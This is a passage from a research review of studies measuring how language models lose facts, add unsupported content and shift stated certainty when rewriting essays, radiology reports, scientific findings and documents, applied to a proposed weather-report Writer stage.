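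The size of the shift depended heavily on the instruction. As measured by one embedding model, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini. "Minimal" edits moved them roughly five to nine times as far, by 0.31 to 0.35 for Gemini and 0.24 to 0.29 for GPT-5 mini, depending on whether the models saw the comments.

Abdulhai and colleagues describe the minimal edit as making only necessary corrections, but they prompted the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. That wording is probably why the model replaced most of the sentences. The result is still useful here because rewriting at equal length is much closer to a Writer's job than correcting grammar is.

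A student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked only to revise for grammar, reversed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the sentence no longer made sense. It also made that conclusion more certain by dropping "perhaps", and added conditions about production costs and efficient implementation.

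Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed a student's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count, and embedding distance can't show how often it happened. Swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" can reverse an essay's conclusion but changes few words, so the embedding might hardly move, while a purely stylistic rewrite might move it a long way. Under the minimal instruction the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, and changes like these may account for some of the measured shift.

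The expert comments concerned claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that received them with a request to fix the grammar had conflicting instructions. Measured with a different embedding model, the shift from grammar edits was 0.012 without the comments and 0.033 with them for Gemini, and 0.013 without and 0.042 with them for GPT-5 mini. The comments therefore seem to account for about two thirds of the larger shifts. A Writer normally gets no critique of the draft's content, so the smaller figures are a better guide to what it would do if it only corrected grammar.

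### Radiology reports for patients

Radiology provides the largest set of error counts for a task like the Writer's. A radiologist writes a technical report on a scan, a model rewrites it for the patient, and other doctors can compare the two. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 rewritten reports. Thirteen of the studies, covering 7,774 reports, gave usable error rates, and their pooled estimate was that 7.2% of rewrites contained an error. Two studies, covering 4,037 reports, also counted clinically significant errors and found them in 0.9% of rewrites.

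Dividing the 353 faulty reports by all 7,774 gives 4.5%, which is lower than the pooled estimate because the pooling method gives small studies more weight than their size alone would. The studies also differed greatly in what they rewrote and how they judged it. Most used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Doctors rated GPT-4 more accurate than GPT-3.5 (4.77 against 4.09 out of 5).

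The studies also mix rewrites of different lengths. Many were longer than the original reports because the models added definitions and explanations, while others were deliberately short. Length matters for judging the Writer because its users can choose how long the report is.

**Rewriting without shortening.** The lowest rates come from a task that changes only the format. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), an open-weight model moved the contents of free-text reports into templates. Junior doctors found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). Among the 50 lowest-scoring reports of each type, the main fault was incomplete transcription in 31 X-ray and 32 CT reports, wrong or misplaced transcription in 16 and 13, and invented content in 1 and 3. Omission can therefore be the most common serious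 fault even when the task doesn't call for leaving anything out.

*Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* (Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of length. GPT-4 rewrote the same 60 cancer CT reports twice, once in full and once as a summary, and three radiologists read each version. In written comments, they noted incorrect statements 15 times for the full versions and 13 times for the summaries. They noted missing information three times for the full versions and six times for the summaries. So shortening may have doubled the omissions without making the remaining statements less accurate.

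The numbers are small, though, and the comments were optional. The prompts also differed in more than length, since only the summary prompt included examples. The radiologists' ratings were inconsistent, as they scored the summaries as more factually correct for lung cancer but the full versions as more correct for bowel cancer.

**Shortening.** In Garg, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline*, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each of 100 CT reports on bowel cancer as a few short paragraphs in English and Hindi. Two radiologists judged 97% of the rewrites accurate and approved 92% without changes. The three inaccurate rewrites contained serious errors. One assumed an operation that the report didn't mention, another presented thickening after surgery as the cancer returning, and the third presented a thickened bladder wall as a sign that the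 disease was progressing.

Omissions were far more common. The rewrites left out minor findings, such as kidney cysts, in 39% of cases. Garg and colleagues designed the system to do this for readability, so most of these omissions were authorised. They also report that the rewrites kept 100% of important findings, but that figure depends on how much detail the reviewers considered important. For one patient with cancer throughout the lining of the abdomen, the reviewers accepted a rewrite that left out some of the affected sites.

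Sunshine, Honce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, tested a similar task on a smaller scale. Four neuroradiologists each rated summaries of 30 reports, giving 120 ratings. They reported missing information in 5% of ratings and no invented findings. They reported problems of emphasis more often, with a finding played down in 18% of ratings and given too much weight in 12%. Neither fact precision nor fact recall would show such a change in emphasis, because the fact is still in the text.

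Severity is just as hard to compare across studies. Garg and colleagues asked whether a report could go to the patient unchanged, while the doctors in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* considered 10.5% of the rewrites potentially misleading. Both judgments differ from deciding whether an error was clinically significant, so the figures of 0.9%, 8% and 10.5% do not rank the systems.

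### Small qualifiers and unrequested advice

All of these studies used ordinary reports, so a model could sometimes get a detail right just because it was the usual one. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by altering 300 reports, for instance replacing "mild" with "severe" or deleting a numbered finding. Six models summarised both the original and the altered versions, and GPT-5 judged whether the summaries reflected the changes.

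The models followed some kinds of change much better than others:

| Kind of term replaced | Changes missed by GPT-5 mini | Changes missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Confidence terms | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptors, such as "substantial" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease | 8.1% | 11.7% |

The rewrites usually kept the name of a disease but often lost the words for its location, its severity or the radiologist's certainty. GPT-5 mini missed 24 of 46 changes involving the word "suspicious". *Assessing the ability of large language models to simplify lumbar spine imaging* reports a similar pattern in a smaller test. Six of the ten errors that GPT-4 made with the better prompt were omissions, and three of those left out the level at which the spinal canal was narrowed. In a weather draft, the equivalent words would be "localized" before "flooding" or "mild" before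 "anomaly".

The miss rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use. A program compared the judge's list of changes with the original word swaps, so a summary that expressed a change in different words could count as a miss. Some altered reports were also implausible, with up to 16 terms replaced. A model that does not repeat an absurd term is unfaithful to its draft but may be closer to the truth.

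The models also often added content. GPT-5 mini, the best of the six, added something unsupported in 28% to 30% of summaries when Paschali and colleagues had swapped terms, and in 14% to 18% when they had only removed content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35% to 36% and 23% to 28% of summaries, respectively, and two small open models did so in more than 60% after term swaps. A detailed prompt with explicit instructions did no better overall than a single-sentence prompt. Using a different Writer may therefore change the number of additions more than rewording its prompt.

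Paschali and colleagues also sorted 100 additions by type. They found 45 recommendations for follow-up, 15 pieces of reasoning, 12 statements of confidence, 11 details and only two invented diseases. The radiologist had not made the recommendations, though many may have been sensible. A weather Writer could make a similar addition by telling residents to avoid travel when the draft says only that heavy rain is likely.

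Whether such advice is an error depends on the instructions. Garg and colleagues instructed the model to end by advising the patient to consult a doctor, which could count as an addition under the definition Paschali and colleagues used. This is one reason not to compare the 28% in one study with the 3% of inaccurate reports in the other.

Two radiologists and the GPT-5 judge each checked 105 summaries by GPT-5 mini, and at least two of the three found additions in 66 of them (63%). That is about twice the highest rate that GPT-5 alone reported for the same model in the main experiment. The samples were different, but the gap suggests that the judge may have overlooked many additions. The two radiologists often disagreed about what counts as an addition. Their F1 score for agreement on additions was 0.46, lower than for anything else.

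### How the draft's style affects the losses

A draft's style also affects how many of its facts survive a rewrite. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' accounts of their symptoms before answering medical exam questions about them. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts when the account was in an unmarked style, but 84% and 81% when the patients spoke in two more distinctive voices. The models answered correctly about 2 percentage points less often with these voices, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the lost facts. Each clinically relevant item that a model added also lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point.

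A Writer would probably lose fewer facts from a Meteorologist's draft than these models lost from the more distinctive accounts, because the draft is orderly prose from another language model. Even at 96% recall, though, the Writer would lose an average of one fact from a draft with 25.

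## Experiments on how confidently claims are stated

Paschali and colleagues tested whether models kept particular words expressing confidence when summarising radiology reports, but not whether the summaries as a whole sounded more or less certain than the reports.

### Why "likely" is part of a forecast

In American forecasts, according to the National Weather Service's *Anatomy of a Forecast*, a "slight chance" of rain means 20%, a "chance" means 30% to 50%, and "likely" means 60% or 70%. Forecasters use no such word at 80% or above. A Writer that shortened "rain likely" to "rain" would therefore raise the stated probability by at least 10 percentage points.

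Some of these words don't look like hedges. For showers and thunderstorms, "scattered" is equivalent to 30% to 50% and "numerous" to 60% or 70%. The Manila draft describes "scattered showers", and a Writer could easily delete "scattered" as a needless adjective.

Official scales can also use words differently from everyday speech. In the National Weather Service's *Graphical Hazardous Weather Outlook*, a "very high likelihood" starts at 36%. Forecasters multiply their confidence that a hazard will occur by the share of the area it should affect, so 60% confidence and 60% coverage give 36%. A Writer that didn't know the scale might reasonably paraphrase "very high likelihood" as "almost certain", which would badly overstate the likelihood.

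In the Da Nang draft, the Meteorologist wrote "likely" and "potential for" without probabilities to base them on, since the forecast table gives amounts of rain but not the chance of it. Sukhorukov and colleagues plan to add ensemble data, which come from many runs of a forecast model, and to attach ranges such as 40–60% to the keywords. For now, the wording is the only record of the first stage's confidence. Losing it would matter to readers, since experts quoted in the review *Forecasting* (2020) hold that stating uncertainty helps the public avoid a false sense of certainty.

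### How to measure a change in certainty

The most direct test of whether rewriting preserves certainty comes from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They define certainty distortion as the share of rewrites that express a different level of certainty from the original. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, then:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

certainty distortion = pairs with δ ≠ 0 ÷ all pairs

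A positive δ means the rewrite is more certain than the original (inflation), and a negative δ means it is less certain (deflation).

Nothing measures c directly. Belem and colleagues first tried classifiers that score one text at a time, but these gave high scores to most sentences and often missed increases in certainty. So they had a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts. They labelled the texts Text A and Text B and didn't tell the judge which was the original. The judge reasons about both and picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B".

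Such judges can favour a text because of its position, so the judge compares every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker answer counts. If they conflict, the pair counts as unchanged. The answers conflicted for 7% to 18% of the scientific pairs, depending on the model and task.

Belem and colleagues checked the judge against 129 people, who together compared 240 pairs. The people agreed with each other only slightly (about 0.25, where 0 is chance). On average, one person's answers had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the consensus of the others, while the judge's had 0.47. The judge therefore matches the average reader better than a single reader does, but single readers match poorly, and any one of the judge's verdicts could easily be wrong.

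They also tested an earlier version of the judge on sentences that models had edited to be more certain, less certain or equally certain, with 100 pairs of each kind. It correctly identified 99 of the weakened sentences and 91 of the strengthened ones. But it also marked 9 of the pairs meant to be equal as increases in certainty and 4 as decreases. Some of these pairs may really have differed, since human checkers disagreed about this group too. Still, a distortion rate of around 13% could be mostly noise, and a slight excess of increases over decreases could come from the judge.

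### How often certainty changed

Belem and colleagues used 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which they chose for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased both kinds of sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a New York Times journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the certainty distortion for each task.

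| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray sentences, paraphrased | X-ray sentences, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

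Every model changed the certainty of claims most often when it wrote news. One original finding was that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make certain wounds regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase, while Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this. Plain paraphrasing caused similar changes. Claude changed a claim that workplace culture "appears to be" a significant factor in prescribing antibiotics to a claim that it heavily influences the decision.

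Most of the shifts were slight. In the news task, the distortion rate drops from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6% if only the judge's "clearly" answers count. The rates also depend on the measure. One of the classifiers found changed certainty in only 6% to 13% of the paraphrased X-ray sentences, compared with 24% to 38% for the judge. The classifier probably missed many real changes, but both measures showed that scientific sentences were affected more than medical ones, so the comparisons between tasks are more reliable than the rates themselves.

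Part of the gap between science and medicine may come from the prompts. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the original, which forces models to replace hedges too. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such rule, and the one for simplifying them included an instruction to preserve all clinical information. Belem and colleagues instead suggest that models may reuse familiar phrasings for general scientific claims because they have seen many such claims in training, whereas they have no prior information about an individual patient.

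### The direction of the shifts

On the scientific findings, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, all the models except Llama inflated certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they deflated it.

If most of the originals were cautious, some imbalance between inflation and deflation would be natural, because a cautious sentence has more room to become confident. Belem and colleagues therefore ranked the originals by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano inflated 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings but deflated only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also inflated about 20% of the most certain findings.

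In a weather report, the least certain sentences are probably the ones most at risk of being overstated in a rewrite. A rewrite could make "a potential for localized flooding" sound much more certain, while a rainfall total is already stated with little uncertainty.

### Larger models

The five models in the table are mostly small, so Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger or newer versions from the same companies.

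| Model | Findings, as news: all shifts | Findings, as news: inflation only | X-ray sentences, paraphrased: all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 24.3% |
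| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% |

Larger Claude models were steadily better at writing news, but hardly better at paraphrasing X-ray sentences. In the news task, GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as GPT-5.4 nano, but in a different direction. It deflated 31% of the findings (the total minus those it inflated), about twice as many as it inflated. So inflation is common but not universal, and a developer would have to test the particular Writer to know whether it inflates or deflates more often. GPT-5.4 mini's low rates look suspicious because the same model was the judge, but the classifier also ranked it best of the three GPT models.

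Companies have since released newer models than any of these, and they may do better.

### Whole documents

A Writer normally receives several paragraphs, so a test on whole documents is closer to how it is used. Belem and colleagues had the five original models paraphrase or summarise 500 academic abstracts, and paraphrase or simplify the full findings of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched claims or sentences in the original with those in the model's version, then compared how confidently each pair was stated.

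In the abstracts, 15% to 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, and they became more certain 3 to 11 times as often as they became less certain. In the X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. The low rates for X-ray reports are encouraging for weather reports, which are also mostly plain measurements with a few hedged judgements.

But these rates are per sentence, and someone checking a Writer might care more about whole reports. Findings in this collection average about six sentences, so if shifts occurred independently, a rate of 2% to 5% per sentence would mean that about 11% to 26% of reports contained at least one. If most shifts fall on the few hedged sentences, the risk for a sentence such as the one about a "likely" front is several times higher than 2% to 5%.

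These results are also less certain than those for single sentences. Belem and colleagues inspected the medical judge's answers on 160 constructed pairs but didn't compare them with independent human ratings, and they had no similar set for the abstracts. The judge also doesn't score claims that have no match, so if a Writer dropped the flood risk from the Da Nang report, the omission would lower fact recall but wouldn't affect this measure.

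### Repeated rewriting and random choice

Some pipelines rewrite a text more than once, for example to shorten it and then to translate it. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, and compared every version with the original. (Other researchers have followed facts, rather than certainty, through similar chains.)

Most of the damage to the scientific findings happened in the first rewrite, and the rates then levelled off. For the X-ray sentences, inflation kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five, while deflation stayed almost flat for all the models. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The first step looks harmless, and comparing each version only with the previous one might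 miss the overall change.

One possible reason for the difference is that the X-ray sentences had more hedges to lose. They contained 4.84 uncertainty words per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. By a rough count, the Da Nang summary has two ("suggesting" and "likely") in about 146 words, or 1.4 per 100. If the density of hedges explains the difference, a weather report might lose most of its certainty information in the first rewrite, as the scientific findings did. However, the two sets of sentences differ in many other ways, and Belem and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.

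They also tested whether the shifts come from randomness. Models usually pick each token partly at random, favoring likelier ones. Under greedy decoding, a model always picks the most likely token. Developers sometimes use this setting to make a system more predictable, but it increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly through more inflation. Perhaps the unhedged wording is often the most likely continuation, and random sampling sometimes picks a hedge instead. A Writer that uses greedy decoding may drop the same hedge each time it rewrites the same report.

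### Instructions to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues tried to reduce this distortion by adding instructions to the prompts for the scientific findings, first to preserve the meaning, then not to hallucinate (invent content), and then to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

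The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation by similar proportions, so the tendency to inflate remained. Only the instruction about certainty removed it. In paraphrases, inflation fell from 26.7% of all rewrites to 19.4% with the full set of instructions, while deflation fell from 23.9% to 20.7%. The errors were then about evenly balanced but still common, and balance across many reports does little to help someone reading only one.

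If the Writer's prompt contains only a general instruction not to change facts, it probably resembles the first two instructions more than the third. A model could follow that instruction and still turn "may" into "will", because it might not treat "may" as part of the fact. An explicit line about certainty is easy to add and seems worthwhile, but it would not justify an unqualified promise that the Writer doesn't change facts.

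The experiment may also understate how much instructions can help. The paraphrasing prompt still included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, so the models had to keep each sentence's certainty while replacing the words that expressed it. A Writer allowed to copy hedges exactly might do better, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Human writers and possible causes

People also overstate findings when they rewrite them. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that the media inflate around 30% of scientific findings. Using their own judge, they found changed certainty in 23.9% of the news sentences that people had written about the same 397 findings, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models on the news task.

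This makes the models look much worse than journalists, but the comparison is not controlled. The journalists had their own goals and probably more context than a single sentence. Belem and colleagues also kept only findings that people had rated as closely matching their news versions, which may have excluded some of the worst human distortions. A fair test would give people and models the same sentences and instructions.

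Models may change how certain a claim sounds partly because they imitate journalists. Science news favours confident language, while radiologists have conventions for expressing degrees of doubt, and models may have learned both habits from their training data. But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because models also changed the certainty of claims when they only paraphrased.

Shortening is another partial cause, since hedges are easy to cut. Shorter rewrites inflated certainty more often. But when Belem and colleagues looked only at news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still inflated certainty in about 45% to 55% of them. A length limit on the Writer may therefore make the problem worse, but removing the limit would not solve it.

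A model might also strengthen the claims it believes. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) gave some reason to expect this, since it had found that models' prior knowledge affects how they interpret words such as "likely". Belem and colleagues asked the models for their views on the scientific findings and compared these with the shifts. The correlation was about −0.1, so belief alone doesn't explain the shifts.

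These experiments do not establish whether the cause is the later stages of training, when developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. Earlier work on question answering found that people give lower ratings to answers that express uncertainty, and that models become more assertive after this training. Nobody has yet shown that the same training changes how models rewrite.

### Tests with forecast probabilities

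No experiment seems to have measured whether hedged weather forecasts keep the same degree of certainty when a model rewrites them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) comes closest. It tested how nine language models put probabilities into words. Each prompt contained 100 simulated estimates from a prediction model, for instance of the chance of catastrophic floods in a region next year. The language model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

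Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared these choices with published definitions of the phrases and found that all nine models tended to overstate the likelihood. GPT-5.4 overstated it by only about 1 percentage point on average, and its typical error in either direction was 8 points. Most of the others had typical errors of 24 to 41 points. Accuracy on this task therefore depends heavily on the model, and a strong one can do it well.

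The models also had to say how certain the prediction itself was, which depends on how widely the 100 estimates spread. Even GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 out of 1 on this, because it kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The test may be a little harsh, since even the widest spread had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so moderate phrases may have been reasonable throughout. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured spread by variance. The result is still a concern for systems like the sister weather system, whose Meteorologist rates its own confidence separately from the forecast.

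A Writer that paraphrases an expression of likelihood has to interpret it first. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested that step in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* by asking 19 models to convert eleven such expressions into percentages. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but usually gave them higher percentages. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. A model that interprets "possible flooding" as an even chance might replace "possible" with a word that most readers find stronger, a problem that copying the word would avoid.

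*ClimateX* (2023) and *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) test models on sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose writers label statements with levels of confidence from "very low" to "very high". The models have to work out the right label, but they don't rewrite the sentences.

Research on weather writing has mostly ignored certainty. Singh and colleagues give their model the ensemble spread, a measure of how much different runs of the forecast differ, but none of their scores measures whether the text reflects it. Their list of professional terms includes no words for likelihood. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) proposes, as future work, giving language models a compact summary of a forecast's uncertainty to turn into prose.

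Applying the results of Belem and colleagues to weather is therefore an inference. It seems reasonable, because every model they tested changed certainty in every task, but the rates varied too much between tasks to apply any one of them to weather. A forecast, like an X-ray report, describes a particular case that the model could not have seen in training, and a lightly edited analysis may lose as little certainty as those reports did. A Writer that turns the same analysis into a lively newspaper bulletin is doing something closer to the news task, where the rates were highest.

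## Experiments with repeated rewriting

A capable model may damage so few facts in one rewrite that an experimenter needs hundreds of texts to measure the damage. It is often easier to rewrite one text repeatedly, using each version as the input for the next, and compare every version with the original. A long series of rewrites also shows whether the damage keeps growing or levels off.

A two-stage report normally goes through only one rewrite, so the loss in the first round matters most, and the end result of a long chain is a poor way to estimate it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article about a library renovation through 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash and tracked 26 details, such as names, dates and percentages. On average, 8.8 details remained at the end. Nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 steps, at about 5% per step, and the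 number then stayed close to nine. Spread evenly over all 100 steps, the same loss would be about 1.1% per step.

A Writer should lose less than this, because the prompt in these chains was to share "the important parts" of the message, which allows omissions. Names, places and the cost of the project tended to survive, while supporting evidence, quotations and hedges disappeared. Asking the model for a final version for human readers restored almost no details (8.8 instead of 8.7), as one would expect when the model no longer has the original. Readers found the final texts of such chains more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts. Readers' approval of a report is therefore weak evidence that the Writer kept the facts.

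### Chains of translations and paraphrases

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate English texts into another language and back, for 100 rounds. The texts were 150 news articles, 150 book summaries and 150 film scripts, each 100 to 200 words long. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and, in some tests, Gemma 2 9B, which are all small and now old. To score a round, the researchers split the new English version into small claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each against the original. This measures fact precision but not recall, so dropping a fact doesn't lower the score.

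Chains through French, German or Dutch lost accuracy much more slowly than chains through Thai. On the news articles, Llama lost accuracy 4.5 times as fast on average with Thai as with French. The hardest chains went through French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round, with the work split at random between Llama and Mistral. After ten rounds, the original supported only 5.4% of the claims, and after a hundred it supported 4%. Nearly all of the loss came in the first ten rounds, though these already included fifty translations.

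When Llama repeatedly translated one news item through Thai, the figure 50,000 stayed in the text for all hundred rounds, but its currency and meaning changed. The original item reported that a lorry driver was fined after the lorry's load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the slab had only damaged a car worth "up to £50,000". After ten, a bus had to pay a $50,000 fine, and after a hundred, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it.

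In a smaller test that is closer to the Writer's job, Mohamed and colleagues had the models repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles, with a prompt to preserve all of the original meaning. The wording moved away from the original quickly, while factual accuracy fell more steadily and was still falling after 100 rounds. Llama alone kept the facts best, and chains that mixed all three models did worst. In a chain of translations, however, adding Gemma slightly slowed the loss of accuracy.

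They also compared three translation prompts, using Llama and 30 articles. The simplest named only the two languages, and the strictest included instructions not to add, omit or modify any details. Stricter prompts preserved more facts. That is some reason to give a Writer detailed instructions, although in the radiology test by Paschali and colleagues a detailed prompt did no better overall than a one-sentence prompt. Small differences between prompts may be easier to see after many rounds than after one.

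The idea for the rephrasing test came from *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez et al., 2024), in which models repeatedly rephrased a text, continued it or wrote something inspired by it. Perez and colleagues measured how the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length changed. These are measures of tone and form, so a text could change a lot on all four without losing a fact.

### Telephone games without an instruction to be accurate

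Telephone games are also common in research that uses language models to simulate human societies. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulation studies, repeats one such game, in which 15 agents pass on a message. The original prompt included an instruction to pass it on "as accurately as possible". According to the audit, this instruction kept the message from being distorted, which is a problem if the agents are supposed to behave like people spreading a rumour.

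Without the instruction, the messages lost similarity to the original significantly faster. They lost it about as fast as when the prompt told agents to be as *inaccurate* as possible, though the difference was close to statistical significance (p = 0.079) and may be real.

A Writer would normally be instructed to be accurate, so the slower rate is the relevant one here. The result also suggests that leaving the instruction out would make the rewrite less faithful to the original. It doesn't show how many facts the instruction preserves, because the experiment measured overall similarity of meaning.

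### Reversible edits in DELEGATE-52

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on longer and more varied work. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every edit in it is reversible. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. A new call, with no memory of the first, then merges the files back into one ledger, sorted by date. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so nobody has to write out a correct answer. The models make ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, rotating through different tasks.

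The reconstruction score after k edits is:

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ after k/2 round trips)

Here s is the original document, ŝ is the reconstructed one, and sim is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate similarity program for each field, because general measures, including GPT 5.4 as a model judge, agreed only moderately with these programs. The recipe program weights ingredients at 40%, steps at 40% and tips at 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not. A reconstructed recipe missing only half of its tips would score roughly 0.9.

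| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The scores after two edits are the most useful ones for a two-stage report because they are the closest to the single edit a Writer makes. Later scores can't replace them, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 almost tied after two edits but were 16 points apart after twenty. GPT 5.4 scored about 94% after the first round trip, which would mean keeping about 97% per edit if both edits did equal damage. But the method cannot show which edit did the damage.

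The documents in the main test have 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, far more than the Da Nang summary, which has about 146 words. Laban and colleagues also cut five documents to several lengths and tested GPT 5.4 on them. At 1,000 tokens it kept 97.3% after two edits and 91.4% after twenty, compared with 90.1% and 59.9% at 10,000 tokens. This is encouraging for short reports, but all five documents were lists of entries, such as a calendar and a playlist. The scores after two edits also vary irregularly with length, from 94.1% at 4,000 tokens to 98.7% at 6,000, so the 97.3% is only a rough figure.

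In the main test, the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that it doesn't need. Leaving these out raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after twenty. A Writer that receives only the draft and the user's preferences has an easier job in this respect.

Giving the models tools did not improve their scores. After two edits, GPT 5.4 scored 89.2% when it could read and write files and run code, compared with 94.3% without these tools. The models often used the tools to write whole files out again, which a system can prevent by allowing only small, bounded edits.

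**Does the loss level off?** After 100 edits, GPT 5.4 had kept less than 60% of the content and was still losing more, though more slowly than at the start. The chains that Ghafouri and Ferrara ran levelled off within about 20 steps. Much of this difference is probably due to the kinds of tasks involved. GPT 5.4 kept about 87% of the content when it repeated one round trip ten times, but 67% when it alternated between different tasks. A model that repeats the same instruction can start handling the text the same way each time, while each new kind of edit introduces new mistakes. A pipeline that shortens a report, translates it and then changes its tone is more like the test with alternating tasks.

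**Changed and missing content.** Laban and colleagues also divided the loss into deletion and corruption by counting elements, such as entries in a ledger:

coverage = min(elements in the result ÷ elements in the original, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − similarity

Suppose that 19 of 20 entries remain after rewriting and the similarity is 0.88. Coverage is then 0.95, deletion is 0.05 and corruption is 0.07. Deletion made up 22% to 27% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 70% to 73% for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano. The stronger models mostly kept the right number of entries but got some of them wrong. Wrong entries of the usual length are probably harder to notice than missing ones, which shorten the document.

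This count treats a missing entry as corruption if the model also invents one, because the total doesn't change. However, when Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures, deletion accounted for between 28% and 43% of them, depending on the model, so corruption was still more common. In several of the radiology studies, omissions were more common than wrong statements, partly because many of the prompts asked for a shorter or simpler text. A Writer's main fault may therefore depend on whether it shortens the report.

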